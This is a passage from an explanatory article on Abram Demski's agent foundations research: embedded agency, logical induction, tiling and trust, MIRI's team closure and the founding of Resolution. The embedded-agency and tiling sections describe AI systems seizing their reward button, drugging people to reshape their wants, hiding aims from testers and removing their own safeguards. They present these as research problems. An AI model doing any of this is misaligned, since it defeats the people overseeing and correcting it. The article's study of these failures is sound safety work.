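Something similar happens to real mathematicians. The axiom of choice, a standard assumption in set theory, implies that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Someone who learns this may reasonably become less confident in the axiom. The troll supplies an endless run of such surprises against whichever side it wants to discredit.

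Demski extended the argument to a scheme of his own, in which the reasoner updates on the fact that T is provable instead of on T itself. He had favoured that scheme because a reasoner would approve of its updates in advance. He worried less about hostile outsiders than about a reasoner trolling itself by happening to look at proofs in a misleading order, which could leave it badly wrong about a statement until someone proved it. During a discussion at MIRI, somebody suggested that the reasoner's mistake was to ignore where its information came from. For example, if a person sees only red balls from a pit, the conclusion they should draw depends on whether someone is choosing which balls they see. Demski could not yet express this idea mathematically.

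Eisenstat designed an untrollable reasoner using Demski's 2012 logical prior. Demski wrote up the result in *An Untrollable Mathematician* in January 2018, and then drew it by hand for a reading group as *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* (2018). Eisenstat kept the prior's random process for drawing sentences, but had it check only for contradictions that show up in a truth table, which a computer can always do in finite time. His new idea was to treat the order of the draws as the order in which the reasoner learns facts. When the fifth theorem it learns is T, the reasoner updates on "the fifth sentence drawn was T", which is more specific than "T is true".

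In effect, the reasoner restarts the lottery after every theorem, from the sentences announced so far. The probability of X is the chance that the process, continued from there, ends up including X. Suppose that each draw has a 2% chance of producing X and a 1% chance of producing not-X. As long as X is undecided, the next draw could settle it either way, so the probability of X must stay between 2% and 99%. A proof of "X implies T" still lowers the probability of X, because drawing not-T would now rule X out. But however many such proofs the troll supplies, they cannot remove the chance of drawing X directly.

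The probabilities also converge. For any X, some large finite set of sentences contains nearly everything the process is likely to draw before it settles X. Eventually, all the logical connections within that set that will ever arrive as theorems have arrived, and later theorems have almost no effect on the probability of X. The final probabilities depend on which theorems arrive, not on their order. If every theorem of arithmetic eventually arrives, the final probabilities are fully coherent. Demski wrote of the reinterpretation that made all this work, "Why didn't I think of that?"

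The guarantee is weaker than the word "untrollable" suggests. One reader of the illustrated version pointed out that the sentences' chances of being drawn must add up to 1, so only finitely many sentences can have a chance above, say, 0.1%. For all the rest, a troll may still be able to move the reasoner from near-certainty to near-disbelief. The reasoner also never learns to recognize the trolling, and after a thousand one-sided theorems it still expects the next sentence to be drawn from the same fixed distribution. Demski continued to call logical induction the gold standard.

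### "Embedded Agency"

The untrollable mathematician is a reasoner facing a subject too large to hold in its head. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), first published as illustrated posts in 2018, treats this limitation as one part of a wider problem with the standard model of an agent.

They compare an agent in that model to a video game player they call Alexei. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold every possible version of the game in his mind, and he never has to think about his own brain, because it is not in the game. AIXI, the ideal learner mentioned earlier, is the mathematical version of Alexei. It starts from Solomonoff's prior and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, so it cannot be part of the computable worlds it reasons about.

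Their other character, Emmy, lives inside her world. She has no fixed screen or controller, is smaller than her surroundings, can examine and alter herself, and is made of the same stuff as everything else. Demski and Garrabrant used these four differences to divide the subject into four overlapping areas.

**Decision theory** is about what it means for Emmy to choose. Suppose an agent that knows its own program can take either $5 or $10. It searches for proofs about what it would get in each case, takes the $5 if it can prove that this pays more, and otherwise takes the $10. Let P be the statement "If I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0." If the agent found a proof of P, it would take the $5. The first half of P would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if P is provable, P is true, and the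 agent's logic can prove this. By Löb's theorem, any system that can prove "if P is provable, then P" can also prove P. An agent that searches long enough therefore finds the proof and takes the $5.

Making the agent act at random now and then would let it learn what the $10 is worth, but Demski and Garrabrant showed that this can mislead the agent about what would happen if it took an action as a policy. For example, a job applicant whose interviewer can read his source code might gain from stealing if he did it rarely and at random, because the interviewer could not foresee it, but he would not get the job if stealing were his policy.

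**Embedded world-models** are models that fit inside the world they describe. A Bayesian learner starts with a complete list of possible worlds and rules them out, but Emmy cannot store even one world in full detail. More memory would not always help. If she has to map the route of an unfinished road, and the builders will read her map and build the road somewhere else, any definite map will be wrong. Game theorists resolve this kind of loop with randomness, as when each player of rock-paper-scissors picks each move a third of the time. Earlier work at MIRI had generalised that solution, but only for agents with unlimited computing power, which Emmy doesn't have.

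**Robust delegation** concerns handing a task to a more capable successor, which might be an AI system or one's own future self. If programmers reward a machine for good work by pressing a button, a clever enough machine will seize the button. One remedy is for the machine to judge each plan by its current scoring system, which gives no credit for tampering with the scores. But if the machine is meant to learn its goals from people, it may have a reason to change the people, for instance by giving them a drug that makes them want only more of the drug. The open problem is how to point a machine at human values without giving it a reason to tamper with whatever it is pointed at.

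**Subsystem alignment** is about conflict among an agent's own parts. Developers often solve a problem by searching through many programs for one that works, and the program they find may have aims of its own. As a simplified case, suppose they want a program that prints only 1s, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. If they cannot understand the code, they have to watch what it prints. Among programs of a given length that eventually print a 0, the longest delay before the 0 grows with program length faster than any computable function, so no computable testing schedule would be long enough for every length.

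Demski and Garrabrant called their work an "informal survey of obstacles", and it solves none of these problems. They said it mostly rearranged MIRI's existing research agenda. They also said they were not predicting specific failures, such as a future AI system losing money because it was bad at hypotheticals. They worried that the basic concepts of agency break down once the agent is part of the world, and that AI developers might still rely on those concepts when they build powerful systems.

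Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at the Open Philanthropy Project, wrote in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* that his organisation had stated strong reservations about MIRI's research when it gave MIRI a grant.

A more specific objection is that there may be no exact theory of agents to find. Physicists can define momentum in one equation, but nobody can write one for the evolutionary fitness of a particular animal, because it depends on the animal's whole body and surroundings. If intelligence is like fitness, the search for precise foundations looks misguided. Demski replied in an online discussion that he thought rationality was closer to fitness, but that this mattered little. The theory of evolution explains why living things resemble one another, and he thought there was something comparable to discover about agents.

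His critics answered that people can build complicated things only on concepts that give very precise predictions, and that someone who wants to know how antidepressants work should study animals taking them. Demski pointed out that biologists had built the theory of kin selection on fitness. He added that computer security requires an argument that rests on a few assumptions, each very likely to be true, rather than an exact model of the attacker.

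He conceded more about timing. He was pessimistic that the theory would arrive soon enough to affect real AI systems, and he thought developers might well make AI more capable without understanding it. He kept working on the theory because he was even more pessimistic about aligning such systems without it, and thought he could contribute most there. The case for the research therefore depends heavily on how badly one expects other approaches to fail, a debate that "Embedded Agency" deliberately did not address.

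### Changing one's mind, and learning norms

Demski's essay "Radical Probabilism" (August 2020) grew out of an online talk he gave that June about the lessons of logical induction. It argues against the view that a rational person changes their beliefs only by becoming certain of an observation and making a Bayesian update on it. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had rejected this view decades earlier. For example, someone who glimpses a cloth in dim light may become 80% confident that it is red without being certain of anything. If they think a red cloth is 90% likely to be theirs and any other cloth 20% likely, they can use a weighted average to find the probability that this one is theirs: 0.8×0.9 + 0.2×0.2 = 0.76.

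Jeffrey went further and allowed changes of mind that follow no rule known in advance. The usual defence of Bayesian updating is that a bookmaker can exploit anyone who updates differently. Demski objected that the bookmaker can do this only by knowing how the person will update. People who are still working through a calculation don't themselves know where it will lead, and they can rationally change their minds just by thinking longer. Anyone with logical uncertainty is in this situation.

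Some constraints survive, including that rational beliefs must eventually settle down. If someone's confidence in a statement keeps falling below 40% and rising above 60% forever, a bookmaker can repeatedly buy bets from them at 40 cents and sell them back at 60 cents. Bayesian updating does not guarantee that beliefs will settle. Suppose a learner thinks a coin comes up heads either one time in three or two times in three, and gives each theory a probability of 1/2, when in fact the coin is fair. Whenever the numbers of heads and tails are equal, the learner is back at 1/2, and the next toss moves one theory to 2/3 and the other to 1/3. With a fair coin this happens infinitely often, so the learner's beliefs never settle. A Bayesian can reply that the learner should have included the fair coin among its theories, but an embedded agent can never be sure that its theories include the truth.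 Demski admitted that this view had not yet given him the new practical tools for reasoning he had hoped for.

Later in 2020, in *Learning Normativity*, Demski turned to what an AI system should learn from people. He defined normativity as correct behaviour, in the sense people try to convey with the word "should". His main example was language. People learn English without knowing all its rules, and the rules they can state don't quite fit how they talk. No speaker is a perfect standard, yet some ways of speaking are better than others. He wanted a machine to learn in the same way, treating no feedback as beyond question. It would also have to accept feedback about how to interpret feedback, and about its own methods of thinking. This could lead to an infinite regress like the one that had troubled him with task queues in 2011, and he aimed to have the machine learn all the levels at once.

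He tried to build such a learner from quantilizers, which "Embedded Agency" had discussed as a way to limit the damage from a flawed goal. A quantilizer picks at random from, say, the top-scoring 1% of a range of options that people trust on average, instead of choosing the option that scores highest. If the scores in the trusted range are too high by c on average, the pick's score will be too high by at most 100c on average. Demski stacked quantilizers so that they could revise their own starting points, but concluded that the result did not fully meet his requirements, especially the one about reinterpreting feedback.

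Jérémy, Adam Shimi and Joe Collman reviewed the agenda on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical safety research. Jérémy doubted the central example, arguing that language has no single ideal for a machine to approach because journalists and novelists follow conflicting norms. He also noted that Demski had not argued that his requirements were critical for safety. Demski was dissatisfied on that point too, and gave further reasons in *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, including that nobody can write down a perfect goal for a machine to maximise. His series on the subject, *Pointing at Normativity*, now has ten posts.

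In "A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality" (2023), Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer extended the approach of logical induction from beliefs to decisions. Their agent faces a long series of choices and cannot work out all the consequences. It chooses among competing hypotheses, each of which consists of recommended actions and promised rewards. They defined a rational agent as one that keeps testing every hypothesis that a fast program can compute, and follows those whose recommendations earn the promised rewards. They proved that such an agent learns to value a bet on remote digits of pi at its average payoff, as it would a fair lottery. They also described the patterns of behaviour that such agents can settle into when they play against one another.

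### Research in private

These publications may be only part of what Demski did. In November 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most new results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. MIRI reasoned that a better understanding of intelligence might help people build dangerous systems sooner, a risk Demski also acknowledged. A year earlier, it had already listed "research closure" among the things it would want from any project building the first generally intelligent AI. It had also begun hiring engineers for new lines of research alongside agent foundations.

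Because of the policy, Demski's public work includes only what he and MIRI were willing to release, so it understates what he did and is unrepresentative. For example, in the summer of 2018, MIRI reported "substantial progress" on tiling, the problem of how an agent can preserve chosen properties when it modifies itself or builds a successor. MIRI didn't say who was responsible, and expected to give details later that year. In the same update, it mentioned that interns were building on Demski's approach to decision theory, which used complete class theorems. These theorems show that, under certain conditions, any decision rule that cannot be improved in some cases without doing worse in others acts as if it were maximising expected value under some prior. Outsiders could tell from such remarks that he was influencing other people's research, but not by how much. A year with few publications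 is therefore only weak evidence that he achieved little, though the secrecy policy is not evidence that he made hidden breakthroughs.

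## Why did he leave MIRI, and what has he done since?

Demski lost his job in mid-2024, when MIRI closed its Agent Foundations team. In 2023 MIRI's leaders had concluded that alignment researchers were very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. They had also found politicians and the public more receptive to warnings than expected. At a US Senate forum that year, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking everyone for their probability of an AI doomsday. In early 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research, with the goal of an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans.

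MIRI did not plan to stop all research. The announcement included a dissenting note from a colleague, who thought research was still what MIRI did best and that its experience with agent foundations could produce theory useful to regulators. The leaders considered giving the team a new focus or making it an independent group, with separate funding from donors and MIRI handling its finances. They decided instead to part ways with the team. A MIRI employee explained that the leaders collectively did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though he personally thought it good that the research existed.

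Some observers found this hard to reconcile with the new strategy, because a halt to AI development only gives people time, which someone has to use to work out how to build the technology safely. Another supporter of the team had drafted an open letter against the closure, arguing that theorists should have this research ready for a period when AI could help them finish it. He changed his mind after talking to the team, because a separate organisation could set its own agenda and raise its own money. But no such organisation formed for some time. The Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) applied for funding for several former MIRI researchers and received relatively little, so the researchers mostly looked for money individually.

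Around the end of 2025, a sceptical donor asked which of MIRI's past projects had succeeded, and how anyone could tell. A MIRI employee, speaking for himself, called the Agent Foundations team a clear success because it had produced a lot of good research and many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. He didn't offer a way to measure that influence. He was judging whether the team had been worth funding at the time, so someone could agree with him and still think MIRI was right to stop funding it.

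### Out of a job

Demski gave his account that August in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*. The discussions that led to the closure had taken much of his research time in the first half of the year, and grant and job applications had taken more. He had been out of work for a little over a month and had no funding yet. He opened an account on Patreon, a site where supporters pay a monthly sum, because he would rather take money from people who valued his work than keep justifying it to grantmakers, though he didn't expect to live on it. One reader pointed out that he would need hundreds of subscribers at his top level to make a salary. Several urged him to add higher levels, and someone soon signed up at $500.

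In the same post he said he felt somewhat burned out on secret work after his years under MIRI's nondisclosure policy. There had always been an idea that if the researchers came up with something good enough, "something would happen", but he never learned what. He granted that it is also hard to explain how public research will affect the future. He also thought that secrecy slowed research down by depriving it of feedback, though some people at MIRI disagreed. This is one insider's impression. He still thought some work should stay secret, roughly the kind that could make AI more dangerous, but he planned to publish more and to open some of his research calls to anyone who wanted to join.

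### Tiling

People inside and outside MIRI had advised him to continue roughly what he was doing, and he named tiling as his main programme. A property tiles when an agent that could change it doesn't want to. The term refers to the way a tile repeats across a floor. A reader asked whether this meant something like high-fidelity copying. Demski answered that an AI might keep whatever makes it safe and change everything else, and that the hard part is trusting something at least as intelligent as oneself, not copying. Nobody can check each of its choices in advance, so the trust has to rest on general principles, such as an understanding of its goals.

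He distinguished two uses for such results. In the AI-AI case, an AI system decides whether to preserve the safety properties of another system or of its own later self. If it would remove its safeguards given the chance, its designers are in effect working against it and must make sure it never gets the chance. In the human-AI case, people decide whether to trust an AI system, which is close to the alignment problem itself. Results for the AI-AI case would help keep good properties in place, while results for the human-AI case would help people decide which properties are good.

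In *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), a call for people to join his project, Demski wrote that researchers might completely solve tiling for agents with limited computing power and still learn little about the human-AI case. He suspected that the solution would apply mainly to AI systems whose values someone had fully specified. People do not know their own values that precisely. Existing models of a machine that learns a person's values assume that the person already knows them, and he wanted a theory without this assumption.

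In earlier research on tiling, an agent would approve a successor once it had formally proved that whatever the successor proves is true. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes the difficulty, known as the Löbian obstacle, that arises when both use the same axioms. By Löb's theorem, which also causes the trouble in the $5 and $10 example, an agent that could prove "if P is provable, then P" for every P could prove anything, including falsehoods. A consistent agent therefore cannot prove that a successor with the same axioms proves only truths. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski has since lost interest in the proof-based approach and prefers to study agents that maximise expected value.

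### "Understanding Trust"

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sets out tiling results for such agents. It treats an agent as a series of moments, each of which makes one decision. One moment trusts another if, given a particular range of possible modifications, it would not prefer to modify the other. A set of properties tiles when earlier moments trust later ones for a range that includes modifications that would violate those properties.

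One of their examples shows how an ordinary agent fails. Omega, a being that predicts people perfectly, flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 on heads. Before the flip, planning to pay is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45 on average, and planning to refuse is worth nothing. But once the agent sees heads, paying only loses it $10, so an agent that updates on what it sees will refuse. Before the flip, the agent would therefore rewrite itself to pay if it could, so its way of making decisions does not tile.

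Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, avoids this. The agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything, so it pays the $10 and has no reason to rewrite itself.

Demski and colleagues proved three theorems about agents of this kind. The first concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, meaning an action for every situation it might meet. They assume that the agent's success depends only on its outward behaviour. Any policy that involves self-modification then has an equally good alternative that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof takes a few lines, but they found the result unsatisfying because such an agent never has to trust a later self whose choices it cannot foresee, and no realistic agent could plan its whole life this way.

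Dai's original version of the theory chooses one action at a time, which is more realistic but can leave an agent wanting to change its own choices. In one example, an agent has to press a red or a green button. The experimenter then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and has it choose again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it is 80% sure that it presses red in the other round, then red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4 and green only 0.2 × $10 = $2. It therefore presses red, although pressing green twice would have paid more, and it would rewrite itself to press green in the other round if it could. The second theorem excludes such cases by assumption. Demski and colleagues disliked this, since the agent then trusts itself only because they have assumed that it considers its own decisions good.

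In the third theorem the agent reasons about its later self. It knows that its later choice will follow the same rule it is using now, but not what that choice will be. Each self-modification can change only one later response. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Forcing a particular later response can be worth no more than the best possible combination of a present action and a later response.
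2. The agent expects that its later self, left alone, will choose a response that makes this best combination possible.
3. Forcing the response therefore gains nothing.

The argument depends mostly on the second step, which requires strong assumptions. One is that the agent expects its later choice to be at least as good as it would if it already knew what that choice was. Demski and colleagues compared this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before finding the move. The agent also needs probabilities about its own probabilities, and the known framework for handling these without contradiction is too demanding to compute. Demski and colleagues called their results sketches and said that tiling theorems had a long way to go before they could offer significant practical advice.

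A realistic version would need an updateless agent with limited computing power. Logical induction allows a reasoner's early beliefs to be almost anything, because the reasoner has not yet had time to think, so an agent that always acted on its earliest beliefs would act on nonsense. Demski and colleagues wanted the agent to use what it learns later unless it has a good reason not to, and they illustrated this with a change to Omega's game. The coin now has an unknown bias, and the agent first watches some practice flips. If Omega takes those flips as given when it predicts the agent's response, the agent should use them too. It should then pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11, because the expected loss, $10 times the probability of heads, is smaller than the expected gain, $100 times the probability of tails. If Omega instead averages over all the practice flips the agent might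 have seen, the agent should ignore the ones it saw and treat the coin as fair. How to make a reasoner with limited computing power behave this way remained an open problem.

### Endorsement and meaning

Before he left MIRI, Demski had been working on a broader account of trust. In *Meaning & Agency* (2023), he defined what it means for one mind to endorse another. Suppose Alice thinks a hidden coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, and Bob has looked at it. Alice endorses Bob's belief if learning that he is 99% sure of heads would make her 99% sure too, and likewise for any other probability. In symbols, P(heads | Bob's probability of heads is x) = x, where P is Alice's probability.

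He extended this from beliefs to choices. Alice endorses Bob as pursuing a goal if she would copy his choice when pursuing the same goal and knowing what he chose. For instance, a visitor being driven to the airport through a strange city cannot predict the turns, but would take the same ones if she were driving and knew them. On this account, seeing something as an agent means seeing it as better than oneself at choosing, at least for some purpose. The definition of agency therefore includes the trust that tiling requires. He distinguished legitimacy from endorsement because people can endorse the wrong things. For example, a user may approve of an addictive drug that has not improved their judgement. But he also thought it would be bad behaviour to build a superintelligence that overrides what people endorse in the name of legitimacy, since its builders would be imposing their own guess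 about what is legitimate.

The essay offers a similar account of meaning, on which a symbol means whatever someone has optimised it to correspond to. A liar who claims to be rich isn't trying to make the words accurate, so they get their meaning from the wider community of speakers, who do try to use them accurately. Philosophers object to theories like this with the case of Swampman, a perfectly formed human who assembles by chance in a swamp. Neither evolution nor learning has shaped his thoughts, so it seems they could not mean anything. Demski replied in "Teleosemantics & Swampman" (2025) that they could, because the best explanation of them is still that their purpose is to match the world, just as a wish to win explains a grandmaster's moves. Neither essay proves theorems, but Demski hoped to build some from the definitions in "Meaning & Agency".

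### Independent work and mentoring

Late in 2024 Demski wrote that he knew of nobody else still working on tiling. He recruited others through AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, where he mentored four people without pay in the spring of 2025. Two of them, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, became his co-authors on "Understanding Trust". In *Understanding Trust project update* (2026), he reported that grants and donations had covered his work for 2025 and 2026. He had also written a follow-up paper, "Communication & Trust", which he considered an incremental improvement. "Understanding Trust" had treated self-modification as a special kind of action that always works, while "Communication & Trust" gives any action some chance of disrupting the agent's reasoning.

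That November he published a post every day at Inkhaven, a writing residency, and found the experience successful but exhausting. In one post he reviewed Condensation, Eisenstat's theory of concepts, in detail. The theory had become his main source of hope that researchers could define notions such as agency and alignment in a way that still holds when a mind changes how it divides up the world.

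By the time he planned his mentoring at MATS for the summer of 2026, he had given decision theory a lower priority in order to model something closer to what happens in the leading AI companies, according to MATS's profile *Abram Demski*. In his new model, one logical inductor represents humanity's scientific and philosophical progress and a second represents the progress of AI, and the question is when the first should trust the second. Both update on what they learn, which avoids the difficulties of updateless reasoning. The model also addresses the human-AI case directly, which the theorems of 2025 did not. MATS expected applicants to be able to read and write proofs, and rated their fit as roughly their philosophical skill multiplied by their mathematical skill.

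Demski had also wanted since 2024 to use AI to speed up safety research. For some time he found the models worse than useless for tiling, because they produced fake proofs that looked good. The models have since become much better at mathematics. For example, AI has refuted the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, given the total number of points. But Demski has said that new tiling theorems need new ideas, which better proofs alone would not supply.

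### Resolution

Resolution, the nonprofit that Demski joined in 2026, is a large bet on this kind of help. Its founders came mainly from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks learn. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, and Daniel Murfet, head of research at Timaeus, led the founding team, which also included Alex Holness-Tofts, Jacob Pfau, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi. They launched it as Sequent but, as Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*, then discovered that a friend of his had started a company with the same name about a month earlier. Two weeks after the launch, they renamed the nonprofit Resolution, partly after a method of proof in first-order logic.

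In its launch announcement, Resolution argued that AI companies' experiments are unlikely to give anyone confidence, before a superintelligence exists, that it will be safe. The founders want principled reasons to expect that a system that behaves well in testing will also behave well where nobody can control the conditions. They know of no single approach that is highly likely to provide this, so they plan to pursue several at once and automate much of the work. AI models would do mathematics and run experiments, while people would supply most of the judgement about what is worth trying. Theory and experiment would each help to catch false progress that the other missed. The founders are not confident that this will work in time, even if the models don't deceive them, because mistakes of judgement can be very hard to detect.

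Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, backed the plan with $160 million, two years after Demski had been asking readers for monthly subscriptions. Resolution described $108 million as a base grant and the other $52 million as conditional on successful hiring and on its computing needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation.

MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, debated Irving at a conference in August 2026. In *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky suggests that neither current human institutions nor anything close to them could align a superintelligence, and Irving signals strong disagreement.

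By 3 September 2026, Jeremy Gillen had announced Resolution's Agent Foundations team, consisting of himself, Demski, Eisenstat, Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. It reunites three former MIRI researchers and continues in the spirit of the team that MIRI closed. Gillen listed three current projects: building on Condensation to understand concepts, developing Demski's work on trust and legitimacy, and looking for better foundations for game theory. The team planned to recruit more experienced researchers soon, and interns and junior researchers later.

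Gillen largely agrees about timing with the people who closed the old team. He wrote that this research, like most AI safety work, is in his opinion unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and that delaying or stopping the race towards it is generally a higher priority. He still sees value in continuing to build the knowledge that alignment will require. He was unsure how much AI would speed up the team's research, and had worried that Resolution's work on automation might also make AI more capable and so shorten the time left. His best guess was that Resolution would avoid this by using existing models well instead of improving them. He asked readers not to take the team's arrival as a moral or technical endorsement of everything else Resolution does.
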